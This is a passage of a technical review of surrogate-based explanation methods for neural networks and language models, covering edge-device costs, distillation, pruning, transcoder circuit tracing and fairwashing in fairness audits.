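| Attention and integrated gradients, 5 steps | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms | measured |
| SHAP, 16 samples | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms | estimated from separate runs |

Basaran and Dressler measured fidelity by treating the attributions as the weights of a linear surrogate and calculating its R² against the network near each input. R² was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 for integrated gradients, which had a median advantage of 0.41 over SHAP and 0.17 over attention. These differences imply that attention was more faithful than SHAP, but elsewhere the paper ranks attention last, with an R² below 0.4, so it is unclear which of the two came second. SHAP was also at a disadvantage because it used only 16 samples, and its attributions varied from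 run to run. More samples would have made it more stable but slower.

A small chip could not add integrated gradients with so little extra time. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so five steps require about as much work as 15 predictions. The A100 can do much of this work in parallel, but the heart patch's ordinary processor would have to do it one step at a time, which would take about 1.2 seconds. Software for microcontrollers often can't run a backward pass at all.

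Heatmaps based on class activation mapping need only the forward pass. Dehghani and colleagues timed them on batches of 16 photographs, but not on a microcontroller. The network and the basic heatmap together took about 43 milliseconds, and the refinements they list added at most 0.2 milliseconds. Single-pass explainers that approximate SHAP are also fast, but they need a second network.

### Explaining only some decisions

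The cold-room computer saved time by explaining only predicted temperature breaks. These made up 631 of 5,619 predictions, so it skipped about 89% of the possible explanations. But it produced no explanation when the network wrongly predicted a normal temperature.

In network security, such a mistake is a missed attack. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) notes that explanations help administrators investigate false alarms and decide whether to lift a block, but that attributions add delay and use resources. Tolay tested several rules for choosing which decisions to explain. Explaining only the predicted attacks saved about half the work on the balanced test, but it covered no missed attacks, because the model had labelled all of them harmless. Explaining only uncertain cases, with an attack probability between 0.40 and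 0.60, saved more than 99.5% of the work but covered almost no attacks of any kind.

His best rule was to explain every case whose attack probability exceeded a very low threshold. He set the threshold at the level that 90% of the missed attacks in a separate validation set exceeded. On the balanced test, this rule covered about 90% of missed attacks and skipped 28% of explanations for the decision tree, 31% for the forest and 32% for XGBoost. Raising the target to 95% reduced the share of explanations skipped to between 15% and 23%.

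The savings depend heavily on how common attacks are. In the data set's natural mix, about 95% of records were attacks, and the 90% rule skipped only 3.3% to 3.7% of explanations. Tolay counted the skipped explanations but did not time the whole test. He projected from the batch of 5,000 that explaining every record would take about 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. By that estimate, the rule would cut the forest's time by a little over four hours, far less than switching to XGBoost would.

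Explaining only selected records doesn't change the fidelity of those explanations, because TreeSHAP computes each record's attributions independently. However, a global surrogate's fidelity on the selected records may differ from its overall average.

Analysts may also overlook a missed attack even when the 90% rule covers it. By Tolay's figures for XGBoost on the balanced test, the rule explains about 62,000 records that the model labelled harmless, of which about 4,100 are missed attacks. An analyst would read about 15 of these explanations for each missed attack. Tolay did not test whether analysts would recognise the attacks.

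### Sending the work to a server

A device can also send its input to a larger computer, which runs the queries and fits the surrogate. For the ESP32, the cable and other overhead took 303 milliseconds per photograph, about as long as 13 inferences. Offloading would therefore save a lot of time for a local surrogate that needs 1,000 queries, if the server were fast, but it would slow down a tree that finishes in microseconds.

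The energy comparison is similar. On the heart patch, 1,000 queries would use over thirty times as much energy as sending a recording by radio, which the patch already does with every alarm.

Explanations from a remote server depend on the internet connection. During the cold-room trial, the connection failed for 22.4 hours, but predictions and explanations continued because the Raspberry Pi produced both.

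Computing explanations on a server instead of the device does not reduce fidelity if the server queries an exact copy of the device's model, including its 8-bit rounding, with exactly the same input. Neither Cheng and Li nor Taguta and colleagues tested server-computed explanations.

### Turning distillation into matrix operations

Special hardware can speed up the surrogate's training as well as the teacher's answers. Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Machine Learning using Tensor Processing Units*, chose a surrogate that a computer can solve for directly instead of improving it step by step. It consists of a single convolution, which slides a grid of weights K across the input X and adds up the products to give the output Y:

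X ∗ K = Y

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and in that form a convolution becomes ordinary multiplication of matching entries. The weights are therefore

K = F⁻¹(F(Y) ÷ F(X))

where F is the transform and F⁻¹ reverses it. For two numbers a and b, the transform is simply a + b and a − b. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the teacher's output is (5, 7). Their transforms are (4, 2) and (12, −2), and dividing the second by the first gives (3, −1). Reversing the transform gives the weights (1, 2). To find the contribution of the second input value, the method replaces it with zero. The surrogate's output changes from (5, 7) to (3, 6), so the contribution is (2, 1).

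For larger inputs, the transform becomes two matrix multiplications, which suit a tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's chip for neural networks. The TPU's central grid can perform 65,536 8-bit multiplications per clock cycle. The computer can also transform each row and column separately, dividing the work among many cores.

Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured the time to explain ten input-output pairs. For an image classifier, this took 551 seconds on a desktop Intel processor, 29 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and 15 seconds on a cloud TPU. For a malware detector, the times were 1,456, 176 and 37 seconds. Even on the TPU, which was part of a system with 128 cores and 64 GB of memory, each pair took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds. Integrated gradients was faster on all three processors, taking 4.5 seconds on the TPU for the ten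 images and 0.8 seconds for the ten malware traces.

The accelerators in microcontrollers offer a smaller gain. The one in the heart patch's chip would cut the time for 1,000 queries from 80 seconds to 21. Using it does not affect fidelity as long as it runs the same 8-bit network that makes the decisions.

The convolution surrogate's fidelity is more doubtful. In the two-number example, the surrogate could have matched any output, because it has as many weights to choose as outputs to match. A perfect match on one pair is therefore no evidence that the surrogate imitates the teacher on other inputs. A convolution is also linear, so doubling the input always doubles the output, which is not generally true of a neural network. Pan and Mishra argue that a convolution is a natural stand-in for networks built mostly from convolutions, but they report no fidelity score for it.

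The researchers offer examples instead. In a recording of the Mirai malware, the surrogate gave by far the most weight to one clock cycle. The researchers traced the program and found that it set the variable that selects its type of attack in that cycle. The explanation was plausible in that case, but a single example can't show how much fidelity the faster method loses.

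## Explaining a large network through a smaller one

A smaller neural network can also stand in for a large one. People can't interpret its weights either, but it runs faster, so an engineer can use it to produce heatmaps or to answer the thousands of queries that a LIME explanation needs. The resulting explanation describes the smaller network, and it applies to the large one only if both reach their answers in the same way. For example, both may label a photograph "boat", one because of the hull and the other because of the water around it.

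### Heatmaps before and after compression

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, trained the image classifier VGG16 to name the objects in everyday photographs, then compressed it in several ways. Their smallest distilled student had an eighth as many channels in each layer, which cut the parameters from 15.22 million to 0.29 million. It learned from both the true labels and the teacher's soft outputs.

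The researchers compared the networks' heatmaps using Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Let A_c be the grid of activations in channel c, and U_c the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that channel, added up over the grid. The heatmap is

M = max(0, Σ U_c · A_c)

so a region is bright if it activates channels that raise the score. For 1,449 of the photographs, people had already traced the outlines of the objects. Park and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps overlapped with these outlines by the area under a curve (AUC). This is the chance, in percent, that a random point on the object is brighter than a random point off it, so guessing would score 50. They also counted how often the brightest point lay on the object. Both measures cover only photographs that the network in question classified correctly. The prediction score in the table is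 mean average precision, which is high if the network ranks photographs containing an object above those without it.

| Network | Parameters | Prediction score | Overlap (AUC) | Brightest point on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 15.22 million | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21% |
| Distilled student | 0.29 million | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26% |
| Distilled student with attribution matching | 0.29 million | 80.86 | 88.06 | 79.12% |
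| Teacher after removing single connections | 0.53 million | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43% |
| Teacher after removing whole channels | 3.27 million | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29% |

Ordinary distillation removed about a quarter of the overlap above chance. But the student was also a much worse classifier, and the two AUC figures come from different sets of photographs because the student got different ones right. A test on ImageNet avoids both problems. Removing 60% of a network's connections barely changed its accuracy, from 73.37% to 73.31%, but lowered the AUC over all the test photographs from 81.64 to 76.01.

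The student's heatmap can be correct even when the overlap is lower. If the student relies on the water, the heatmap explains the student correctly and misleads only someone who takes it as an explanation of the teacher.

To keep the heatmaps alike, Park and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L_total = L + β · ‖ M_s / ‖M_s‖ − M_t / ‖M_t‖ ‖

L is the usual loss, M_s and M_t are the student's and the teacher's heatmaps, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a heatmap's squared values. The weight β was 50 for the student in the table. Suppose the teacher's heatmap is (4, 3, 0) and the student's is (0, 3, 4). Dividing each by its ‖M‖, which is 5, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the distance between them is 1.13. A student heatmap of (8, 6, 0) would add nothing to the loss, because dividing by ‖M‖ removes differences in overall brightness. The version in the table also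 leaves out randomly chosen channels at each training step, to discourage the student from imitating the heatmaps only superficially.

The cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's heatmaps rose from 0.563 to 0.842, where 1 means identical patterns. Matching the heatmaps takes extra computation during training but none on the device.

A student could learn to produce the right Grad-CAM heatmaps while still relying on the wrong evidence, so Park and colleagues also tested three attribution methods that were not used in training. Matching closed 93% of the AUC gap between student and teacher for Grad-CAM, and 77%, 73% and 50% for the other three. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be real, but it looks larger than it is when measured with Grad-CAM.

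Overlap with the objects also differs from agreement with the teacher. A half-size student trained with matching scored an AUC of 88.89, slightly above the teacher's, but its heatmaps had a cosine similarity of only 0.859 with the teacher's. Cosine similarity is the better measure of how well the student explains the teacher, because a heatmap that covers the boat is a poor explanation of the teacher's answer if the teacher relied on the water.

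### Language models with layers removed

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word separately. Engineers can often remove several attention layers with little loss of accuracy. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, tested how this affects explanations. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models, each of which had 32 or 36, and used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain 200 examples from each of eight data sets.

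They used two measures of how well an explanation fits the model. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's confidence after deleting the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of words in the explanation. Sufficiency is the average fall when the model gets only those words. For example, if a model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without the top words and to 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The table gives some of the results for LIME.

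| Model and task | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, yes-or-no questions | 0 | 77.7% | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2, yes-or-no questions | 8 | 76.5% | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3, yes-or-no questions | 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3, yes-or-no questions | 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3, yes-or-no questions | 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 | 0.125 |
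| Llama-3, sentiment of tweets | 0 | 52.0% | 0.016 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3, sentiment of tweets | 8 | 62.4% | 0.217 | 0.191 |

Llama-3 answered the yes-or-no questions as accurately as before after one layer was removed, but deleting the words LIME ranked highest had much less effect. Removing three more layers restored most of the effect. Pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of the study's 80 combinations of model, data set and attribution method.

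Part of the decline may come from the measures. Pruning often makes a model less confident, so its confidence has less room to fall when words are removed. The measures also test how well LIME explains the pruned model, not whether that model still relies on the same words as the original. To check the latter, Tropeano and colleagues compared the most important words for the two models. Removing one layer left Mistral's list almost unchanged on easy science questions. In most combinations of model and task, the lists became less similar as more layers were removed.

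Four people also marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts. The explanations matched these marks about as well after pruning as before, so a reader would probably not notice the change.

### Cheap language models as proxies

To save money, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, explained expensive language models through cheaper ones. A pruned model starts as a copy of the original, but other companies had often trained these cheaper models separately. One LIME explanation took 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o took 50,000 queries and cost more than $100 at the prices of the time. They instead ran LIME or Kernel SHAP on a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and used the resulting linear model to explain GPT-4o.

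They measured fidelity to the large model by varying the input and counting how often the linear model, fitted to the small model's answers, predicted the large model's answer. The table gives the average results for LIME on 2,210 sentences that the models classified as positive or negative. Qwen and Llama are families of models with public weights, and the numbers after their names are parameter counts in billions.

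| Model that LIME queried | Fidelity to that model | Fidelity to Qwen 72B | Fidelity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 98.8% | 28.1% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 86.2% | 81.1% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3B | 91.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 91.3% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Llama 8B | 88.8% | 85.9% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 90.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

The smallest model's explanations were the most faithful to its own answers but by far the worst at explaining other models' answers. With two possible answers, 26% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model probably gave the same answer to nearly every input, which is easy for a linear model to imitate.

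Liu and colleagues therefore screen each cheap model before using it on a task. They take inputs on which both models give the same answer, and for each one compute

d = q_proxy − 0.9 · q_own

where q_proxy is the fidelity of the cheap model's explanation to the expensive model, and q_own is the fidelity of the expensive model's own explanation. The cheap model passes if the average of d is above zero with 99% confidence after at most 50 inputs. For Qwen 72B, 0.9 times 90.5% is about 81.5%. Judging by the averages in the table, which also include sentences on which the models disagree, the three larger proxies would pass and the 1.5B model would narrowly fail. The paper's headline figure of over 90% fidelity is relative in the same way. An explanation that passes may match the expensive model on only about 81% of the variations.

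In a second check, both models answer each new input once, and if their answers differ, the system uses the large model for the whole explanation. A local explanation accounts for a particular answer, so one from a model that gave a different answer would be of no use.

Liu and colleagues report savings of up to 88% for GPT-4o across their tasks. When the cheap model runs locally, their cost ratios for LIME imply savings of 93% on the sentiment task and 82% on multiple-choice exam questions. The fallback probably accounts for much of the difference. If two models disagree on 15% of questions, the saving cannot exceed 85%, even if the cheap model is free.

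On average, 98.9% of the models that the screening approved were suitable, but with LIME it also rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the suitable ones. The explanations were good enough for some practical work. In one test, the researchers deleted the least important worked examples from prompts for chemistry questions, as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. They could delete 49% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 41% using the cheap model's, and 29% by choosing at random.

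Liu and colleagues cite research finding that large language models behave alike on similar inputs, which could explain why models from different companies share explanations. Training on much of the same text probably contributes. On sentiment, any competent model also has to react to a word like "dreadful", so shared explanations may reflect the task more than they reflect GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues expect the match to weaken on problems that need complex reasoning, where the expensive model is more likely to use steps that the cheaper one can't reproduce. The fallback would protect the explanation only when the two models' answers differ.

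The same method could speed up explanations on a small device. If the heart patch also stored a student ten times as fast as its network, 1,000 queries on the ordinary processor would take 8 seconds instead of 80. An engineer could do the first screening on a large computer, and the patch would need only one extra run of the student to check each alarm.

### Comparing sentences with prototypes

LIME scores each word, which can be hard to follow in a long text. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) built a surrogate, ProtoSurE, that explains a language model's classifications sentence by sentence. A pretrained network, the encoder, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. ProtoSurE measures how similar this list is to those of 10 to 100 prototypes, each of which represents a typical kind of sentence. It then multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results.

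In one hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the class "positive", so the sentence contributes 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87. A sentence about helpful staff contributes 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70, and one about breakfast contributes 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The total score for "positive" is 2.02, well above the score for "negative".

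ProtoSurE learns from the language model's labels. Two smaller terms in the loss penalise prototypes that lie far from every real sentence or overlap with each other. A nearby real sentence then serves as each prototype's description. Across four language models and four data sets, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model in 89.58% of cases on average. Agreement was close to 99% for some models on hotel reviews but only about 70% for one model on encyclopedia entries. With 128 training texts, agreement was already between 80% and 85% in most cases.

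Wei and colleagues also gave attributions from the language model to the surrogate, so that the surrogate would emphasise the words that had influenced the model's answer. This raised agreement by less than one percentage point, and it requires access to the model's internals.

To test ProtoSurE's reasons as well as its labels, the researchers deleted the sentences it ranked highest and measured how much confidence the language model lost. This measure, called comprehensiveness, averaged 0.235 for ProtoSurE and 0.164 for integrated gradients, the best of the four other methods. So the sentences that ProtoSurE picks do affect the language model's confidence. However, the test doesn't show whether the language model uses anything like the prototypes. The breakfast sentence may well have influenced the model without the model comparing it to a typical sentence about breakfast.

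The encoder is itself a black box, so a reader can't check why a similarity is 0.92. ProtoSurE also scores each sentence separately and ignores sentence order. In the hotel review "They promised us a spotless room. We did not get one", the first sentence would probably count in the hotel's favour.

### Replacement models built from sparse features

Another approach is to replace only certain parts of the teacher and check the replacement at every layer, not just at the end. In language models, researchers usually replace the MLP layers, which are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to train transcoders to replace these layers. A transcoder is a wider layer that takes the same input as the MLP and predicts its output, but with only a few units active at a time. Researchers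 call these units features, although they are not features of the input, and work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it. A transcoder is larger than the layer it replaces and is easier to interpret only because so few of its units are active at once.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present the version that Anthropic developed, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Training minimises

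Σ ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖² + sparsity penalty

where y_l is the real output of the MLP in layer l, ŷ_l is the transcoder's prediction, and the penalty rises with the number and strength of active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. Around a hundred were active at each word.

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLPs and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues chose difficult cases, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, errors in each layer carry over to the next and can add up.

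To study a single prompt, the researchers add error terms that correct the transcoders' outputs. If an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, they add a constant 0.8. They also keep the attention pattern fixed, meaning which earlier words each word draws information from. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original's output, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input. On another prompt, the right correction might be −0.3. Perfect agreement is therefore not evidence of a good explanation, and neither is Kernel SHAP's exact match on the original input.

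A more informative measure is how much of the answer the features account for. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of the influences that lead from the prompt to the answer, with error terms as unexplained nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the answer from the prompt through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or words instead of error terms. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a set of separate transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78.

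More recent figures are higher, though they come from different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents open software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on the small language models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training one transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next word as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 50%, because Anthropic's covers only words the original was unsure of and because any error terms in a replacement push its agreement towards 100%.

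*DifFRACT* (2026) tested an image generator with transcoders in place of all 32 MLPs and no error terms. The generator still put objects in the right places and kept the overall style, but it changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. A user could rely on this replacement to study composition, but not fine detail.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by making the same change inside the local replacement model and the original model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. An explanation that spans many layers is therefore less reliable than a single step in it.

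The method fails on some prompts. When a user asked Claude for malware in oddly capitalised, misspelled text, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. The graph also leaves out how the model selected which earlier words to use, because the attention pattern is fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces the attention layers as well. Each replacement layer accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the output of the layer it replaced.

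### Right outputs by the wrong route

Checking every layer limits how far a replacement can differ from the original, but the replacement may still use a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. With varied data, the transcoder learned the layer's own method, which uses one unit for each number's positive values and another for its negative values. When Olah made one list account for 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised that list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original layer did not treat the list specially. Memorising the list reduced the sparsity penalty because one feature could replace three.

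*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a related problem, in which a surrogate matches a network's output but misses one of its steps. The researchers hand-built a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer tests the two pairs, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the answer. The real network failed when the researchers cut the connection between its layers, which shows that it relied on the second step, and separate transcoders for each layer captured that step.

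The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Activating another feature in a later layer increases the penalty, while letting an already active feature write to more layers increases it only slightly. This is because the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, and four contributions of length 1 at right angles to each other have a combined length of 2, not 4.

It is less certain whether large models have the same problem, because nobody knows their true mechanisms. In an online account of the work, the researchers describe how Gemma-2-2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that Gemma had simply memorised "sell". Separate transcoders also revealed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing this feature changed "sell" to "selling" and had a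 similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented, which Gemma could not have memorised. This is good evidence that the general feature affects Gemma's output, although the researchers accept that the cross-layer account of the MIT licence could still be right.

*Planning or Improvisation* (2026) found that the choice of transcoder can also determine how strong an effect appears. The study changed features to try to redirect a language model to a different word in a poem. The best result with each transcoder ranged from a fourfold to an about ten-million-fold increase in that word's probability, and the ranking of these results depended on the transcoder, not the language model. Large ratios can also mislead, since one 33,860-fold increase raised the probability to only 0.9%.

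Olah's proposed remedy resembles the one that Park and colleagues used for heatmaps. It adds a term that penalises differences in how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in the input:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input. The whole table takes a lot of computation, so Olah compares the responses to changes in random directions. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature. Olah warns against matching the table perfectly in a real model, because its units respond to several features at once and some of their responses are unrelated to the feature in question.

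To address the cross-layer shortcut, the researchers suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. One reader of their online account had tried this on the language model Qwen 3 and found that it barely changed how unevenly the active features were spread across the layers.

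## Where surrogates mislead

Suppose a bank's network decides on 1,000 loan applications, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. It approves 540 of the majority's applications (60%) and 10 of the minority's (10%). A surrogate makes the same decision on every majority application but approves 60 of the minority's, including the 10 that the network approved. They disagree on only 50 of the 1,000 applications, so the surrogate's fidelity is 95%. Yet the surrogate approves 60% of both groups, and an inspector who took it as an explanation of the network would conclude that the bank treats them alike.

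### Fidelity within a group

This is the worst case for a group of that size. Let ε be the share of all cases on which surrogate and teacher disagree, p the group's share of the cases, and ε_g the disagreement within the group. The mismatches inside the group can't outnumber the mismatches overall, so p · ε_g ≤ ε, and therefore

ε_g ≤ ε / p

If a surrogate disagrees with the black box on 5% of cases (ε = 0.05) and a group makes up 10% of cases (p = 0.10), the surrogate can be wrong about half the group. If all those mismatches go in the same direction, its approval rate for the group is off by 50 percentage points. At 99% overall fidelity, the rate can still be off by 10 points. If the group makes up only 1% of cases, a surrogate with 99% fidelity can be wrong about every member.

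Mismatches in opposite directions cancel out in an approval rate. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the exact relation for two groups:

surrogate's gap − teacher's gap = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

A surrogate can be equally faithful to its teacher in two groups and still change the gap between their approval rates. If it matches the teacher for 95% of people in each group, but wrongly approves the other 5% in group 1 and wrongly refuses the other 5% in group 2, the gap (group 1's rate minus group 2's) shifts by 10 points.

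### Measured differences between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much fidelity differs between groups on four public data sets, withholding each person's sex or race from all the models. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, when the teacher was a small neural network.

| Prediction | People | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
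| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | race (five groups) | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | race (two groups) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

For the law students, averages understate the problem. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall figure with LIME and 13.5 points below it with the additive model. When the teacher was a logistic regression, a linear model that converts its sum into a probability, no gap exceeded 4.5 points, probably because the surrogates could copy a simple teacher more easily.

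LIME's 20.6-point gap between the sexes on the income data is remarkable because the researchers tested each local surrogate only on the person it was supposed to explain. The surrogate's label differed from the network's much more often for one sex than for the other. Kernel SHAP showed no gap, but only because its linear model is built to match the teacher on the explained input. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features.

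A surrogate's fidelity is often lowest for a group other than the minority. Across the 16 combinations of data, teacher and global surrogate, it was lowest for the majority in seven, the minority in six and an intermediate racial group in three. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for one sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below its fidelity for the other, which is possible only if the sex with lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the people. An engineer therefore has to measure fidelity for every group, not just the smallest.

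A large difference in fidelity also need not distort a comparison between groups. In the same LIME test, the average errors in the predicted probabilities differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes. Many of the mismatches must have been close to the 0.5 cutoff or cancelled out. Individual explanations were much less reliable for one sex, but an inspector who compared the average predictions for men and women would have been nearly right.

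Balagopalan and colleagues tried to even out fidelity across groups, with mixed results. For trees, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size in the training data. This didn't help on most data sets, and it made the difference considerably larger on the intensive-care data when the teacher was a logistic regression. For LIME, they gave extra weight to variations that a first fit had got wrong. This reduced the differences on three of the four data sets when the teacher was a neural network, though differences of one or two points remained.

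They also trained a fairer teacher on the law-school data, and the tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. Part of that drop came from a change in the training data. The original teacher had learned from equal numbers of passes and failures, while the fairer one learned from the natural mix, in which 95% of students pass. An ordinary teacher trained on the natural mix had a gap of only 3.9 points. The fairer teacher was also much worse at predicting who would pass.

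The harm from these differences is less clear. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction and its explanation, and estimated that unequal fidelity would lead to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law-school applicants, or about a third of one percent. The estimate depends on how often people decide correctly with good and bad explanations. The researchers took the figures for good explanations from an earlier experiment on beer reviews, but chose the figures for bad ones because they seemed reasonable.

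### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

A company accused of discrimination would have reason to prefer a surrogate like the bank's. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating the false impression that a model is fair. They showed that some rule lists imitate an unfair model reasonably closely but look much fairer than it is. In the table, unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and the teacher is a random forest.

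| Data | Groups | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The reoffending list disagreed with the forest on a quarter of cases, which should make a careful reader suspicious. The income list is more worrying because it hid 7.2 points of the gap with mismatches on only 9.2% of cases. By the bound above, mismatches on 3.6% of cases or fewer can be enough to hide that much if they all fall in the smaller group and go in the same direction.

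Local explanations offered even less protection. The researchers looked at 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the forest, in neighbourhoods where it treated men and women differently. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no difference between the sexes among similar people. But each list had to match the forest only on that one woman, so even a list that gives everyone the same answer would pass. The result is mainly a reason not to accept a local surrogate without a fidelity figure for the neighbourhood.

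In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with more kinds of teacher and four definitions of fairness. Surrogates whose measured unfairness was at most half their teachers' still had fidelity above 96% on bank-marketing data, 92% on income, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on reoffending. The teachers' gaps on the credit-card data were four points at most, so halving them hid very little. On income, the teachers' gap in favourable predictions was 16 or 17 points, and a surrogate with 92% fidelity could show a gap half that size.

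### Checks and their limits

In the 2021 experiments, surrogates' fidelity usually dropped very little when they were tested on people they were not made for, so an auditor looking for a drop might not catch a misleading one. Surrogates also stayed faithful to models they were not built to imitate. One with 95% fidelity to a neural network on the income data matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95% of cases. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading explanation without a noticeable loss of fidelity.

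Comparing fidelity across groups is more informative. In Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues' *Washing The Unwashable*, the auditor works out how many of the teacher's approvals and how many of its refusals the surrogate approves in each group. In the bank example, the surrogate reverses none of the network's refusals in the majority but 50 of 90 (56%) in the minority. The method combines such differences into one number, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs only the surrogate and, for a set of people, their data, their group and the company's decisions.

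The difficulty is that honest surrogates also make unfair models look fairer. Suppose a surrogate approves a share T of the teacher's approvals and a share F of its refusals, and that both shares are the same in every group. If the teacher approves a share b of some group, the surrogate approves F + (T − F)b. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × teacher's gap

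With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a surrogate unintentionally shrinks a 20-point gap to 16 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out some understatement as long as the teacher is unfair and the surrogate is imperfect. In practice, T and F also differ between groups, as the fidelity gaps in the law-school data suggest, so a surrogate built without intent to mislead can also reveal unfairness or even exaggerate the gap.

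How much unfairness a surrogate can hide depends on the auditor's threshold. Using reoffending data, Shamsabadi and colleagues studied a teacher with a fairness gap of 21.4 points. They asked how fair a surrogate could look without being caught if the company knew the auditor's method. At a threshold of 0.2, it could look completely fair. At 0.1, it had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points, so it could still hide half the unfairness. With a lower threshold, companies could hide less, but more honest ones would be falsely accused. The right value varies with the data and the teacher.

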